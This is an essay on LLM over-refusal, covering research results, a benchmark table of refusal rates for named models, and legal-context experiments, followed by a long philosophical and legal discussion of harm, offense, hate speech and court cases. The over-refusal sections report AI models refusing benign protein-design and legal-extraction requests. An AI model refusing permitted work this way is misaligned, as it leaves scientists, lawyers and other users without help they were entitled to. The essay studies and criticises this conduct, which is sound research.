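Paired benign examples have the clearest numbers supporting them. In the political persuasion experiment, they cut refusals of acceptable requests by about 29 percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by about 4 points, from 91.88 to 87.72 percent. The test had 1,539 requests of each kind, so the model answered about 443 more acceptable requests and about 64 more harmful ones. If both kinds were equally common in practice, the change would be worthwhile unless answering a harmful request were more than about seven times as bad as refusing an acceptable one. For a category that covers only mild discomfort, the change is clearly worthwhile.

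*Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes adding a stage called contrastive refinement before refusal training. In this stage, the model learns to represent toxic prompts and merely toxic-sounding ones differently, so that training it to refuse the first has less effect on how it responds to the second. The researchers report less over-refusal on several benchmarks with little loss of safety or general ability. However, they used XSTest's 250 safe prompts in this stage and also list XSTest among their tests, so the score on that benchmark is weak evidence that the method works on new prompts.

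Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why models refuse harmless prompts even when training includes them with the correct answers. They found that harmful examples push a model in very similar directions, so their effects add up and can outweigh the correction from the harmless examples. Their method removes those directions from the updates that harmless examples produce, and also trains the model to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently. It reduced over-refusal by up to 14.03 percent more, in relative terms, than the next-best method they tested.

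*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* trains a model with two separate rewards on harmful prompts, one for exploring harmful ideas in its private reasoning, up to a cap, and one for giving a safe final answer. Working out what a dangerous reading of a request would involve is meant to help the model recognize when the request has a harmless one. The researchers report that the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusals among open models of its size and performed about as well as a rival with seven billion parameters.

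OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards helpful replies within safety limits. OpenAI tested it on illicit, erotic, hateful and sensitive requests, and found that it maintained or improved safety in every group while making replies more helpful. More than half of the test prompts were in the illicit group, so the overall result reflects dangerous requests more than offensive ones.

As with paired examples, these methods only help a model follow the categories that its developer has chosen, even if those are badly drawn.

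### Biology and criminal law

Specialists often need to discuss subjects that appear on every list of harms. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three, with the same task but a different protein in each request. In one set, the benign version concerned EGFR, a human protein, and the riskiest concerned a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. Fixed rules based on public databases determined the risk level, so "benign" here means that the protein is human and has no biosecurity warning.

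The models refused 20 percent of the benign requests in May 2026, but the average hides enormous differences.

| Model | Benign requests refused | Riskiest requests refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
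| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of benign requests more than doubled, while refusals of the riskiest ones were already at 100 percent. A company might accept many false alarms about biology because a single miss could be catastrophic, but on this test the extra caution caught nothing more at the highest risk level. Weidener and colleagues also found that 99.8 percent of the refusals from Anthropic's models fell under the same stated reason, which they take as a sign of a policy filter using stock replies. Their results may therefore reflect how Anthropic deploys its models more than what the models learned in training.

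Models can refuse more often when a user honestly explains that they work in criminal law. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,000 benign OR-Bench prompts. Adding a statement that the user was a defense lawyer or worked for a national supreme court raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20. The increase was significant for three models. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused only 21 prompts without the statement, and adding it made little difference.

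The models then had to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. Adding the supreme court statement to the prompt raised Llama 3.1's refusals from 19.0 to 40.3 percent across three languages, and from 18.8 to 69.0 percent in English. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none of the paragraphs with or without it. The harm categories in each model's training were the same for both prompts, so a large part of over-refusal depends on how a model interprets the context.

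### The experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments varies only the number or kind of harm categories and then measures refusals of benign requests. They vary the amount of safety data, the benign examples, the wording of refusals or the training method. *Data Advisor* compared training data from its search for new categories with data from a method without one, but didn't test for over-refusal. So the claim that a longer or stranger list of harms causes over-refusal is still an inference. It is plausible for categories that cover subjects with many innocent uses, but less so as a general rule about longer lists.

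A direct test would train copies of one model on the same number of refusals, spread over 10, 100 or 1,000 categories, with the same refusal wording and benign examples. A second comparison would keep the number of categories fixed and replace some clear harms with categories based on offense or paternalism. Both comparisons would test the models on two sets of requests: harmless ones that sound dangerous, as in XSTest, and plainly offensive or contrarian ones that set back nobody's interests.

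López-Ávila and colleagues have already used their pipeline to build a second dataset, about religion, with roughly 37,000 to 41,000 refusals in each version, but they haven't reported any training on it. Replacing half of the political refusals with religious ones would show whether two topics cause more over-refusal than one. Testing the resulting models on jokes about religion would show whether the second topic had also made them refuse material that is offensive but not harmful.

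## What makes something a harm rather than a hurt?

To test whether doubtful categories cause over-refusal, we first have to decide which categories are doubtful, and that requires a definition of harm. Philosophers and judges have argued about how to define it since John Stuart Mill published *On Liberty* in 1859. Under Feinberg's definition, the standard modern one, a harm is a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs that person. By this standard, an insult that spoils someone's evening is usually a hurt and not a harm, though there are serious arguments that some insults are harms.

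### Harmful acts or preventable harms

Mill wrote that the only purpose for which society may use power over a competent adult against his will "is to prevent harm to others". *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* describes two readings of this principle. On the narrow reading, which D.G. Brown defended in 1972, society may interfere only with conduct that causes harm, or is at least of a kind that tends to. On the broad reading, which David Lyons defended in 1979, society may also interfere with harmless conduct if doing so would prevent harm to others.

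Suppose a man walks past a drowning child. He didn't push her in, so punishing him is hard to justify on the narrow reading unless failing to act can count as causing her death. The broad reading easily justifies punishing him, because a duty to rescue would save children. Mill thought society could compel people to perform easy rescues and to testify in court. His view seems to favor the broad reading, but it may also fit the narrow one, since he suggested that people can cause harm by doing nothing.

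Mark Tunick defended the narrow reading in 2024, using Mill's 1870 testimony to a royal commission. Mill opposed the Contagious Diseases Acts, which restricted prostitutes to limit sexually transmitted disease. He complained that the law targeted the women and not their clients, who were the ones infecting innocent people. Tunick argues that this complaint makes sense only if society may interfere only with those who directly cause the harm.

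*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* replies that Mill was willing to have the women examined if the men were examined too. He had other reasons for focusing on the men, such as his belief that examinations degraded women more. Elsewhere he favored punishing policemen who were drunk on duty and pursuing people who received stolen goods, though in both cases someone else commits the crime that does the damage. These examples count against Tunick's version of the narrow reading, but they don't prove the broad one, because a receiver of stolen goods is still part of the chain of events that leads to thefts.

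More recent writers have also slid between the two ideas, according to *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015). Duff and Marshall think lawmakers need both. A good driver who exceeds the speed limit on an empty road may endanger nobody, but a limit that binds everyone saves lives.

The choice of reading makes a large difference to a harm taxonomy. On the broad reading, a developer has some reason to refuse all questions about household chemicals if doing so would stop one poisoner, and the only remaining objection is the burden on everyone else. On the narrow reading, the developer would first have to show that such questions tend to be harmful, and most of them aren't.

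### A setback that is also a wrong

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg counted as harms "only setbacks of interests that are wrongs" (quoted by Duff and Marshall). An interest, in his sense, is something a person has a stake in, so they are better off when it goes well and worse off when it goes badly. One person wrongs another by violating their rights without a justification or excuse.

| Case | Is an interest set back? | Is the person wronged? | Is it a harm? |
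|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster empties a pensioner's savings account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new bakery takes half of an old bakery's customers | Yes | No | No |
| A friend breaks a promise of a lift to a concert that turns out to be canceled | No | Yes | No |
| A diner overhears a joke that he finds stupid | No | No | No |

Consent usually removes the wrong. A boxer whose opponent breaks his nose has suffered a setback but hasn't been wronged, because he agreed to the fight.

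Some of Mill's interpreters don't think a harm has to involve a wrong. According to *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Mill thought that the losers in fair competition do suffer harm, but that society shouldn't intervene because competition benefits people generally. Either view lets the new bakery stay open. On Feinberg's view the old baker hasn't been harmed, while this reading of Mill requires weighing the old baker's losses against the benefits of competition. If a developer adopted the broader definition but skipped the weighing, their chatbot would refuse to help with business plans.

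Feinberg gave most weight to "welfare interests", the things people need for almost any kind of life. They include staying alive, physical health, freedom from absorbing pain, emotional stability, the ability to keep friends, a minimal income and some freedom from coercion. More ambitious goals, such as writing a good novel, depend on them, so a novelist who loses her eyesight or her home may also lose the means to write.

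Most hurts leave these interests untouched. A stubbed toe, a foul smell and an afternoon's embarrassment are unpleasant, but they pass. A hurt becomes a harm when it is so intense or lasts so long that it damages something the person depends on. One cruel message from a stranger is normally a hurt, but daily messages that make a teenager afraid to go to school for months are a harm, because they set back her education, her friendships and perhaps her health.

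The same reasoning sorts some of the categories that *Data Advisor* generated. "Social Isolation" describes a harm, because cutting people off from their friends to make them miserable attacks a welfare interest. Unsettling someone's philosophical beliefs is usually only a hurt, because it causes a few hours of confusion and nobody has a right to avoid good counterarguments. But the boundary isn't sharp. Feinberg's list of welfare interests included freedom from groundless anxieties, and an advocate could argue that many worries belong in that category.

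Other philosophers doubt that any definition of harm will do what liberals want. Holtug's *The harm principle* (2002) argues that if every negative effect on a person counts as harm, the harm principle will not protect liberty enough. It considers several versions based on people's welfare and finds none of them plausible. Requiring that a harm also be a wrong avoids this problem but creates another, which Joseph Raz identified. According to Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Raz holds that people can't judge whether something is a harm until they have judged what rights and duties everyone has. The concept of harm therefore can't explain where those rights and duties come from.

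Raz's point is a serious objection to basing a moral theory on harm. It matters less for sorting harm categories, because many rights are not in dispute. Nobody needs a theory to know that the fraudster has no right to the pensioner's savings. Where people do disagree about rights, Feinberg's definition won't settle the argument, but they still need to have it, because showing that someone is upset doesn't establish a harm.

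### How large, how likely and at what cost

Not every harm justifies a restriction, and Feinberg offered several maxims for deciding which ones do. One is that the law should ignore minor harms, because enforcing a rule against them would do more damage than they do. Another is that the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before lawmakers may act. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a child's death would be reason to close a playground, though the same chance of a bruise would not.

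The value of the conduct also matters. People reasonably accept more risk from an ambulance that runs a red light than from a teenager who runs one to show off to his friends. When two people's interests conflict, Feinberg compared how vital each interest is to its owner, how far other private and public interests support it, and whether it is morally decent, so a sadist's interest in watching someone suffer gets no weight.

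Some harms arise only when many people's actions add up. One household that burns coal hardly changes a city's air, but a million households can make it deadly. A lawmaker then has to consider the combined effect and divide the restrictions fairly.

Feinberg didn't think anyone could turn these maxims into a calculation. *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (Harcourt, 1999) quotes his view that lawmakers must rely on "fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas". That is a problem for a pipeline that stores each harm only as a short name, because a reviewer then has almost nothing to weigh. "Hacking", for example, covers both shutting down a power station and guessing the password to a sister's game account.

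### When harm depends on someone else's choice

Most of the dangerous information a chatbot could provide harms nobody until someone uses it. An explanation of how locks work doesn't harm a homeowner unless a burglar reads it and decides to break in. Philosophers of law call this remote harm. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* uses the example of people who beg quietly in the street. According to the "broken windows" theory, their presence signals to criminals that nobody is policing the area, so the police arrest beggars to prevent other people's crimes. The paper objects to punishing people merely for influencing what others choose to do.

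Mill was cautious about holding speakers responsible for what others do. He thought people should be free to argue that killing a tyrant is morally right. In his view, instigating a killing could deserve punishment, but only if an overt act followed and was at least probably connected to the instigation. A newspaper could publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but someone who said the same to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house could be punished.

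The central question in Andreas von Hirsch's *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996) is when it is fair to hold a person answerable for what others later choose to do. He and Andrew Simester developed an answer in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). Ferzan's review of the book, *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013), sets out their reasoning.

They begin with a standard analysis, in which a lawmaker takes three steps:

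1. Estimate how serious the eventual harm would be and how likely it is.
2. Weigh that against the value of the conduct and the amount of freedom a ban would take away.
3. Check whether a ban would violate a right, such as privacy or free expression, that rules it out whatever the balance.

Simester and von Hirsch think this isn't enough for remote harms, because it treats a person's freedom as just another factor to be weighed. They add that the person must be "normatively involved" in the other's choice. Encouraging a crime or giving advice for it counts as involvement, but doing something that others might imitate does not. For products, they consider the core function. Military flamethrowers, unlike cars, have no legitimate uses, so someone who supplies one is involved in what the buyer does with it. In borderline cases, they would also require that the supplier intend the buyer to use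 the product for crime.

They also require the eventual harm to be something that would justify a ban if the conduct caused it directly. They therefore reject the argument that the law should forbid drugs because drugs weaken the work ethic, since laziness isn't a crime. A developer could use the same requirement to reject a category for satire that might lower people's respect for politicians. Losing respect for a politician isn't a wrong, so causing that loss doesn't make a joke a remote harm.

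Simester and von Hirsch devised the core-function test for products, and extending it to information, such as facts about poisons, is an inference. A toxicologist who tells a woman the best way to poison her husband is involved if she poisons him. A toxicologist who prints the same information in a textbook for medical students is not involved in a poisoning by a reader, because the book's function is to help doctors treat patients. Most strangers who ask which garden plants are toxic, without giving a reason, have a dog, a toddler or a new flower bed, so it would be unfair to blame whoever answers for what a rare poisoner does with the answer. Step-by-step instructions for growing and releasing a deadly pathogen are different, because they have very few innocent uses.

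Ferzan thinks their account is too narrow. Suppose someone, for no good reason, leaves a weapon where he knows a violent man may find it. He hasn't advised or encouraged anyone, but it is hard to see why he should escape responsibility. She would ask whether he took an unjustified risk with other people's safety, whoever does the damage. She admits that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to decide which risks are justified.

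Her approach fits a chatbot better in one respect. A toxicologist answering one stranger can reasonably assume the stranger is harmless, but a company whose chatbot answers the same question a million times can be almost certain that a few of the people asking are not. The company can still justify answering questions about garden plants, because the answers protect many children and pets and give a poisoner little that a library wouldn't. But it can't ignore the risk just because someone else makes the final choice.

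A refusal can also rest on a guess about what the user will be tempted to do later. Simester and von Hirsch object to banning harmless conduct on such a guess, because it treats a competent adult as a child who can't control himself. A man who asks how to pick a lock has given no sign that he will break into a house. Ferzan agrees that the state shouldn't punish people on a prediction, but she thinks a stated intention changes what others may do to stop the person who states it. If the man adds that the lock is on his neighbor's door and the neighbor is away, he can't complain when people treat him as planning a break-in.

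### R v Labaye

In *R v Labaye*, decided in December 2005, the Supreme Court of Canada based a legal test for indecency on harm. The case concerned the owner of a Montreal club where couples and single people met for group sex. The club interviewed prospective members and kept a doorman at the entrance. The sex took place only in a third-floor apartment, behind one door marked "Private" and another with a combination lock. A trial judge convicted the owner of keeping a common bawdy-house, and the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

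Canadian courts used to judge indecency by what the community would tolerate. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges replaced that standard with one based on harm and acquitted the owner. According to the summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2005), prosecutors must now prove two things beyond a reasonable doubt.

First, the conduct must by its nature cause harm or a significant risk of harm, in a way that threatens a value endorsed by the Constitution or a similar fundamental law. The judges recognized three kinds of harm:

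- exposing the public to conduct that seriously limits people's freedom to live as they choose
- predisposing others to antisocial behavior
- physically or psychologically harming the people who take part

Second, the harm or risk must be so great that it is "incompatible with the proper functioning of society". Judges must apply both requirements objectively and on the basis of evidence.

The prosecution failed at the first requirement. Nobody had seen the sex unwillingly, because the club admitted only people who were already interested. There was no evidence that it encouraged antisocial acts or attitudes, and nobody had pressured or paid anyone to have sex. The participants' only risk was sexually transmitted disease, which the majority set aside as unrelated to indecency.

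The majority also stated that its list of three kinds of harm is not closed, which makes the test resemble open-ended expansion. But a prosecutor who proposes a fourth kind still has to connect it to a fundamental value, show that it reaches the required degree and produce evidence, while *Data Advisor*'s prompts impose no such conditions.

The two dissenting judges thought harm should be one factor among several. In their view, fundamental social and ethical considerations can justify a criminal law even if nobody is harmed. They objected that the new test left out values that Canadians as a whole believe the law should protect, and that its three kinds of harm could not cover every situation that might be indecent. They would have upheld the conviction, partly because the club was a business that the public could easily enter.

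The demand for evidence has proved difficult to apply. *Reconstitutions of Harm*, a study of later cases, concludes that *Labaye* left an "evidentiary vacuum" that judges must fill largely with circumstantial evidence and even inferences. Guesswork seems especially likely when the alleged harm works by changing other people's attitudes, since few prosecutors could trace a particular assault to something the attacker once watched. An AI model judging harm without access to evidence would always have to rely on inference.

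### When everyone pleads harm

Harcourt argues that the harm principle has collapsed "under the weight of its own success". Mill, Hart and Feinberg treated harm as a threshold, so a lawmaker who couldn't show that conduct was harmful had no case for banning it merely as immoral. By the 1990s, Harcourt writes, people who wanted to ban such conduct had learned to describe their objections as claims about harm.

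In 1998, for example, 14 Chicago neighborhoods voted to close their bars and liquor stores. The mayor's campaign focused on home values, children and the quality of life rather than the sinfulness of drink. New York's mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, justified arrests for minor offenses such as graffiti by arguing that disorder leads to murder and robbery. When San Francisco and New York moved to close gay bathhouses in the 1980s, the stated reason was AIDS. Campaigners against drug laws changed their arguments too. They had once called marijuana use a victimless crime, but they began to emphasize the harm caused by the war on drugs. Once both sides can point to real harms, the harm principle provides no way to compare them.

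One reply to Harcourt is that claiming harm doesn't prove it. The trial judge in *Labaye* found that the club caused social harm, and the Supreme Court rejected the finding for lack of evidence. But this reply works only where the evidence is weak. AIDS was killing thousands of people, so nobody could dismiss the argument about bathhouses in the same way.

Another reply is that Harcourt's argument affects some versions of the harm principle more than others. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, points out that writers have defended many harm principles and that many objections apply to only some of them. Duff and Marshall report that he distinguishes 24. If preventing some harm is enough to justify a ban, almost any ban will qualify. A ban is much harder to justify if the conduct must also wrong someone and the person must be answerable for the result. Giuliani's argument would then be hard to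 defend, because a teenager with a spray can isn't answerable for a murder that a stranger commits three streets away. Simester and von Hirsch reject such arguments because the later crimes have too little to do with what was wrong with the original act.

Harcourt acknowledges that Feinberg excluded minor harms and discussed probability and aggregation, but argues that these maxims can't settle cases with serious harms on both sides. *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* (2004) goes further and describes the principle as empty, so that advocates can give it whatever content they like.

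Harcourt is right that a definition of harm can't rank serious harms against each other, but a reviewer can reject many doubtful categories without ranking them. For example, a request for a moral dilemma to discuss in class doesn't set back anyone's interests. The definition is least useful for the most controversial categories, and hate speech is the best example.

### Hate speech and dignity

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that hate speech attacks people's dignity as well as hurting their feelings. By dignity he means their standing as ordinary members of society, which lets them go to work, shop and take their children to school without having to defend their right to be there. He argues that hate speech undermines their assurance that others will accept them.

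A poster telling shopkeepers not to serve Muslims attacks the standing of every Muslim in town, including one who shrugs it off. A cartoon mocking Muhammad may cause much deeper distress without denying that Muslims are equal citizens. On Waldron's account, then, distress is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of harm. He is mainly concerned with material that remains visible, such as posters and leaflets, and less with remarks shouted in anger.

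Critics question whether a poster lowers anyone's standing, especially if it disgusts most people who pass it. The effect would be hard to measure, which weakens any case for restriction that depends on it. Some defenders of Waldron's approach reply that hate speech can be an act of discrimination in itself. Putting up a shop sign that bars Black customers, for example, is already a way of excluding them, apart from any exclusion it leads to later. This reply is strongest when the speaker controls something, such as a shop or a job, and weaker for an anonymous comment that nobody obeys.

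Ronald Dworkin objected on grounds of democratic legitimacy. He argued that if the state silences people who oppose anti-discrimination laws, it weakens its right to enforce those laws against them, because they never had a fair chance to argue against the laws. Waldron replied that opponents can still make their case in less vicious terms, and that legitimacy is a matter of degree.

Waldron's distinction is useful even to someone who rejects hate speech laws, because it separates two kinds of request that a hateful-content category would combine. A leaflet urging landlords to turn away Jewish tenants attacks Jewish people's standing. The tweet about dumb blonde white girls that DeepSeek-V3.1 declined to write is nasty, but it doesn't suggest that anyone should lose a home, a job or a vote. It is probably closer to offense than to harm, though someone who thinks such jokes keep women out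 of serious jobs would disagree.

### Do bigoted insults harm?

Insults aimed at individuals are harder to classify, because they cause pain directly and some research links them to poor health. Bell (2021), in *John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle and Free Speech*, argues that a modern conception of harm should include their effects. She cites recent evidence, which Mill didn't have, that bigoted speech harms individuals both directly and through systemic oppression. If that is right, society can restrict such speech under Mill's principle without a separate principle about offense.

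*Bigoted Insults, Harm, and the Intentional Infliction of Pain* replies that this would justify too much, because people with illiberal attitudes can also react strongly enough to damage their health. For example, a man might be so disgusted by seeing the gay couple next door kiss goodnight that he sleeps badly for years and develops high blood pressure. His health would have suffered at least as much as that of many people who hear a slur. If damage to health makes the slur a harm, it is hard to explain why the couple's kiss isn't a harm too.

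Feinberg's definition can separate the two cases, because the couple violate none of their neighbor's rights. But a defender of Bell's conclusion would then have to show that the slur does violate a right, and evidence about health can't show that. Waldron's argument about dignity might show it for some insults.

Intent also seems to distinguish harms from hurts in the clearest cases, but not in all of them. Someone who shouts a slur at a stranger usually means to cause pain, while the couple aren't thinking about their neighbor at all. But a man who tells a bigoted joke to his friends may not want to hurt the colleague who overhears it, and a satirist may want to hurt the minister she is mocking.

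Bell's view is most plausible for insults that accumulate. A single slur may do no lasting damage, but someone who hears one every week for 20 years could well become ill. Feinberg's reasoning about coal smoke might then apply, with each insult adding a little to a serious harm. It is hard to decide how much of the total harm any one speaker is responsible for, especially when the speakers have never met.

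The reply to Bell is a good reason to be wary of categories that rest only on evidence of distress. Suppose an automatic pipeline proposed the category "content that causes lasting emotional distress" and cited studies of people who had heard racial slurs. The wording would cover the slurs, but also a love story about two men if it upset enough readers badly enough.

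## When can offense alone justify a restriction?

Restricting a category of content that upsets people without harming them could still be justified if preventing offense were a good enough reason. Feinberg thought it sometimes is, and he defended this view in *Offense to Others* (1985), the second of his four volumes. His argument is strongest when people can't avoid what offends them, so it gives little support for refusing to write something offensive for the one person who asked for it.

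### The passengers on the bus

Feinberg asks the reader to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers behave appallingly. Brubaker, who reviewed Feinberg's book in 1986, counts 31 variations in six groups. Someone scrapes his fingernails across a slate, diners eat vomit, mourners jeer as they smash a corpse's face, and couples have sex in the nearby seats. Nobody is injured, but the reader would miss the appointment by getting off. Feinberg expects most people to agree that the law may forbid at least some of this.

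Under Feinberg's offense principle, preventing serious offense to others is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if the prohibition would probably work and no less burdensome method would work as well. Other considerations can outweigh this reason, so the principle alone doesn't justify a ban.

Feinberg compared offense to a nuisance, such as a foul smell or a piercing noise. Simpson explains in *Regulating offense, nurturing offense* that all kinds of offense capture a person's attention. For example, a passenger can't prepare for an appointment because the scene across the aisle keeps intruding. This small loss of liberty gives even a liberal a reason to care about offense. Because offense depends on attention, people can't be offended by something they never notice, whereas a pickpocket can harm a man who never finds out.

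### Both sides of the balance

Feinberg weighs the seriousness of the offense against the reasonableness of the conduct that causes it.

The seriousness of an offense depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts and how many people would feel it. Offense is less serious if people can easily avoid the experience. A pornographic film offends fewer people, and less seriously, in an adult cinema than on a screen above a town square. Someone who chose the experience has little ground for complaint, so a person who buys a ticket to a horror film can't object to the blood. Offense that comes from unusual sensitivity also counts for little. If a man feels sick whenever he hears the word "moist", other people don't have to stop using it.

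On the other side, conduct is more reasonable if it is important to the person doing it or valuable to society. Feinberg follows Mill in treating the free expression of opinion as socially valuable in itself. He also considers whether the person could cause less offense by doing the same thing at another time or place, whether the motive is spite, and whether the conduct is normal for the area. For example, loud music at midnight is easier to defend in a nightclub district than outside a hospital.

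The balance favors liberty from the start, so conduct must cause great and widespread offense to justify a ban. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Feinberg wanted penalties for offensive behavior to be light, like a parking ticket.

He had proposed a stricter version in a 1973 chapter, *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. It required that almost anyone chosen at random from the whole nation would take offense, and that people couldn't avoid the experience without unreasonable effort. He concluded that the principle gives no reason to suppress obscene books. "When an 'obscene' book sits on a shelf, who is there to be offended?" he asked. Readers who want the book aren't offended, and anyone who opens it by mistake can close it. He made an exception for restrictions on sales to children.

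The later version is more flexible because it treats the size of the offended group as only one factor among several. Requiring nearly everyone to take offense would leave a small religious group unprotected against insults that most people find trivial. But under the later version, a large and angry majority's offense can weigh heavily against an unpopular minority.

### Offense at what happens elsewhere

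Some acts appall people who never witness them. Many would be horrified to learn that a neighbor was mutilating corpses in his basement, even if no sound or smell escaped. Feinberg called this profound offense. People find the thought of the mutilation unpleasant because they already believe it is wrong, whereas they think scraping fingernails on a slate is wrong because the sound is unpleasant.

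Profound offense could remove the principle's limits because it is intense and nobody can avoid it by looking away. H.L.A. Hart warned that if the law protected people from distress at merely knowing what others do, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objects to.

Feinberg's reply to people who want to punish unwitnessed acts, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), depends on what they object to. If they object to their own discomfort, the offense principle applies, but discomfort at the mere thought of an act is usually too slight to justify punishing it. If they object that the act is wicked whether or not anyone knows about it, they are relying on legal moralism, which Feinberg rejects.

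He allowed for cases where the offense becomes personal. A widow who learns that researchers smashed her dead husband's face in an experiment has a personal complaint that a stranger reading about it in a newspaper does not. Advertising can also bring private acts into public view, as a neon sign offering cannibalism and incest would.

Brubaker thinks this will persuade only people who are already liberals. Someone sure that the law should forbid desecrating corpses may take the dilemma as a reason to give up liberalism. Brubaker also finds a tension with Feinberg's earlier argument that punishing criminals expresses the public's condemnation. Most of the public never witnesses the crimes, so its wish to condemn them looks much like profound offense.

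This argument matters for chatbots because most people who object to a chatbot's private replies will never see them. They object to knowing that someone can get an obscene story on request. By Feinberg's reasoning, their discomfort counts for very little unless they can show that the story wrongs someone.

### Does the conduct have to be a wrong?

Feinberg didn't require people to have good reasons for taking offense. If virtually everyone predictably takes intense offense at something with hardly any value, he wrote, "prohibition seems reasonable even when the protected sensibilities are not."

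Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, consider this a serious mistake. In their example, a stranger's Day-Glo orange tie may irritate people, but the wearer has no duty to protect their taste. They are more worried by the case of begging. If begging irritated enough people strongly enough, Feinberg's balance could favor a ban, even though the beggars have no other way to live.

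They therefore require that the conduct also be a wrong to someone. Insults can meet this requirement because people have a claim not to be deliberately demeaned. Exhibitionism can too, because people have an interest in not being drawn into a stranger's intimate life against their will. Breaking a social convention isn't enough. If a town still had a convention against people of different races touching in public, a mixed couple who held hands would upset many onlookers but wouldn't wrong any of them.

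They also argue that punishment treats an offender as blameworthy, so the state needs to show that the person did something wrong, and disliking the conduct doesn't show that. A chatbot's refusal on ethical grounds also implies that the user asked for something wrong, so it needs a similar justification.

Feinberg left this requirement out because asking people for their reasons could bring legal moralism back in. People often can't explain why something disgusts them, and when they try, they tend to appeal to conventional morality. Simester and von Hirsch answer that a genuine wrong has a victim who was not treated with respect, while a merely immoral act may have no such victim. They admit that people will disagree about which conventions deserve protection.

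Their more tentative claim is that offense may never justify a criminal ban unless it also leads to harm, and they find it hard to think of an attractive case for a ban where it doesn't. If sex on buses became common, for example, many people would stop taking the bus and lose something that matters to their lives. Racist insults can make it harder for members of a minority to take part in public life.

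Even so, they would keep a separate offense principle, because offensive conduct usually expresses something and the law should be especially careful about suppressing expression. They use avoidability to illustrate how offense differs from harm. A city can't excuse assaults on 15th Street by pointing out that 14th Street is safe, but it can reasonably allow nudity on a marked beach that others needn't visit.

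Simpson instead objects that regulating offense may produce more of it. He distinguishes an immediate jolt of aversion from the lasting resentment that can follow when someone decides the experience was intolerable. A person who glimpses a sports player's genitals through torn shorts will probably forget about it, while the same sight from a flasher may trouble them for a long time. Simpson argues that laws against offense encourage people to treat the first jolt as a serious grievance. He concedes that this depends partly on evidence he doesn't have. If he is right, chatbots that lecture people about tasteless jokes might have a similar effect, though this is speculation too.

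### How courts have treated offensive speech

In 1968, Paul Cohen walked through a Los Angeles courthouse wearing a jacket with the words "Fuck the Draft". A California court sentenced him to 30 days in jail for disturbing the peace by offensive conduct. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the US Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that people in the corridor could protect their sensibilities "simply by averting their eyes". He held that the government may silence a speaker to protect an unwilling audience only if it shows that the speech invades substantial privacy interests in an essentially intolerable way.

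The result fits Feinberg's balance well, since the words were a political protest and looking away took no effort, but other American decisions do not. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court let the broadcasting regulator act against an afternoon broadcast of the comedian George Carlin's "filthy words" routine, partly because children might be listening. According to Brubaker, Feinberg thought that an unwanted obscenity on the radio was a mere "mosquito bite" and that listeners could turn it off. He also called *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973) absurd. That decision allowed a state to ban obscene films even in a cinema that advertised discreetly and admitted only consenting adults. He argued that the real basis for the ban was moralism, since there were no unwilling viewers to protect.

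The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a section on sex. An English court fined him under the obscenity laws, and the authorities destroyed copies. The case is famous for the European judges' holding that freedom of expression protects even ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" the state or part of the population. But they ruled against Handyside by 13 votes to one, because they gave national authorities considerable freedom to decide how to protect morals, especially those of young readers.

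International standards on hate speech ask what the speech is likely to cause. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states must prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted in 2012, recommends six questions for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime:

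- **Context:** What were the social and political conditions at the time?
- **Speaker:** What standing did the speaker have with the audience?
- **Intent:** Did the speaker mean to incite people against a group?
- **Content and form:** How direct and provocative was the speech, and was it, for example, an argument or a work of art?
- **Extent:** How public was it, and how many people did it reach?
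- **Likelihood:** How probable and how imminent was the resulting harm?

None of the six depends on how upset anyone was. A militia leader who uses the radio to urge listeners to drive out a minority during a civil war could meet all of them, while a man who tells his brother a vicious joke about the same minority meets few, if any. A chatbot asked to write either text would usually have the content but no information about the speaker's standing or the size of the audience. It should therefore be cautious about judging by content alone, though a request for a speech telling people to burn down a particular mosque tonight leaves little doubt.

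### How Britain tried to replace "grossly offensive"

British lawmakers recently tried to move the law from offense to harm. Section 1 of the Malicious Communications Act 1988 made it a crime to send someone an indecent or grossly offensive message, a threat or a falsehood in order to cause distress or anxiety. Section 127(1) of the Communications Act 2003 made it a crime to send a grossly offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing message over a public network.

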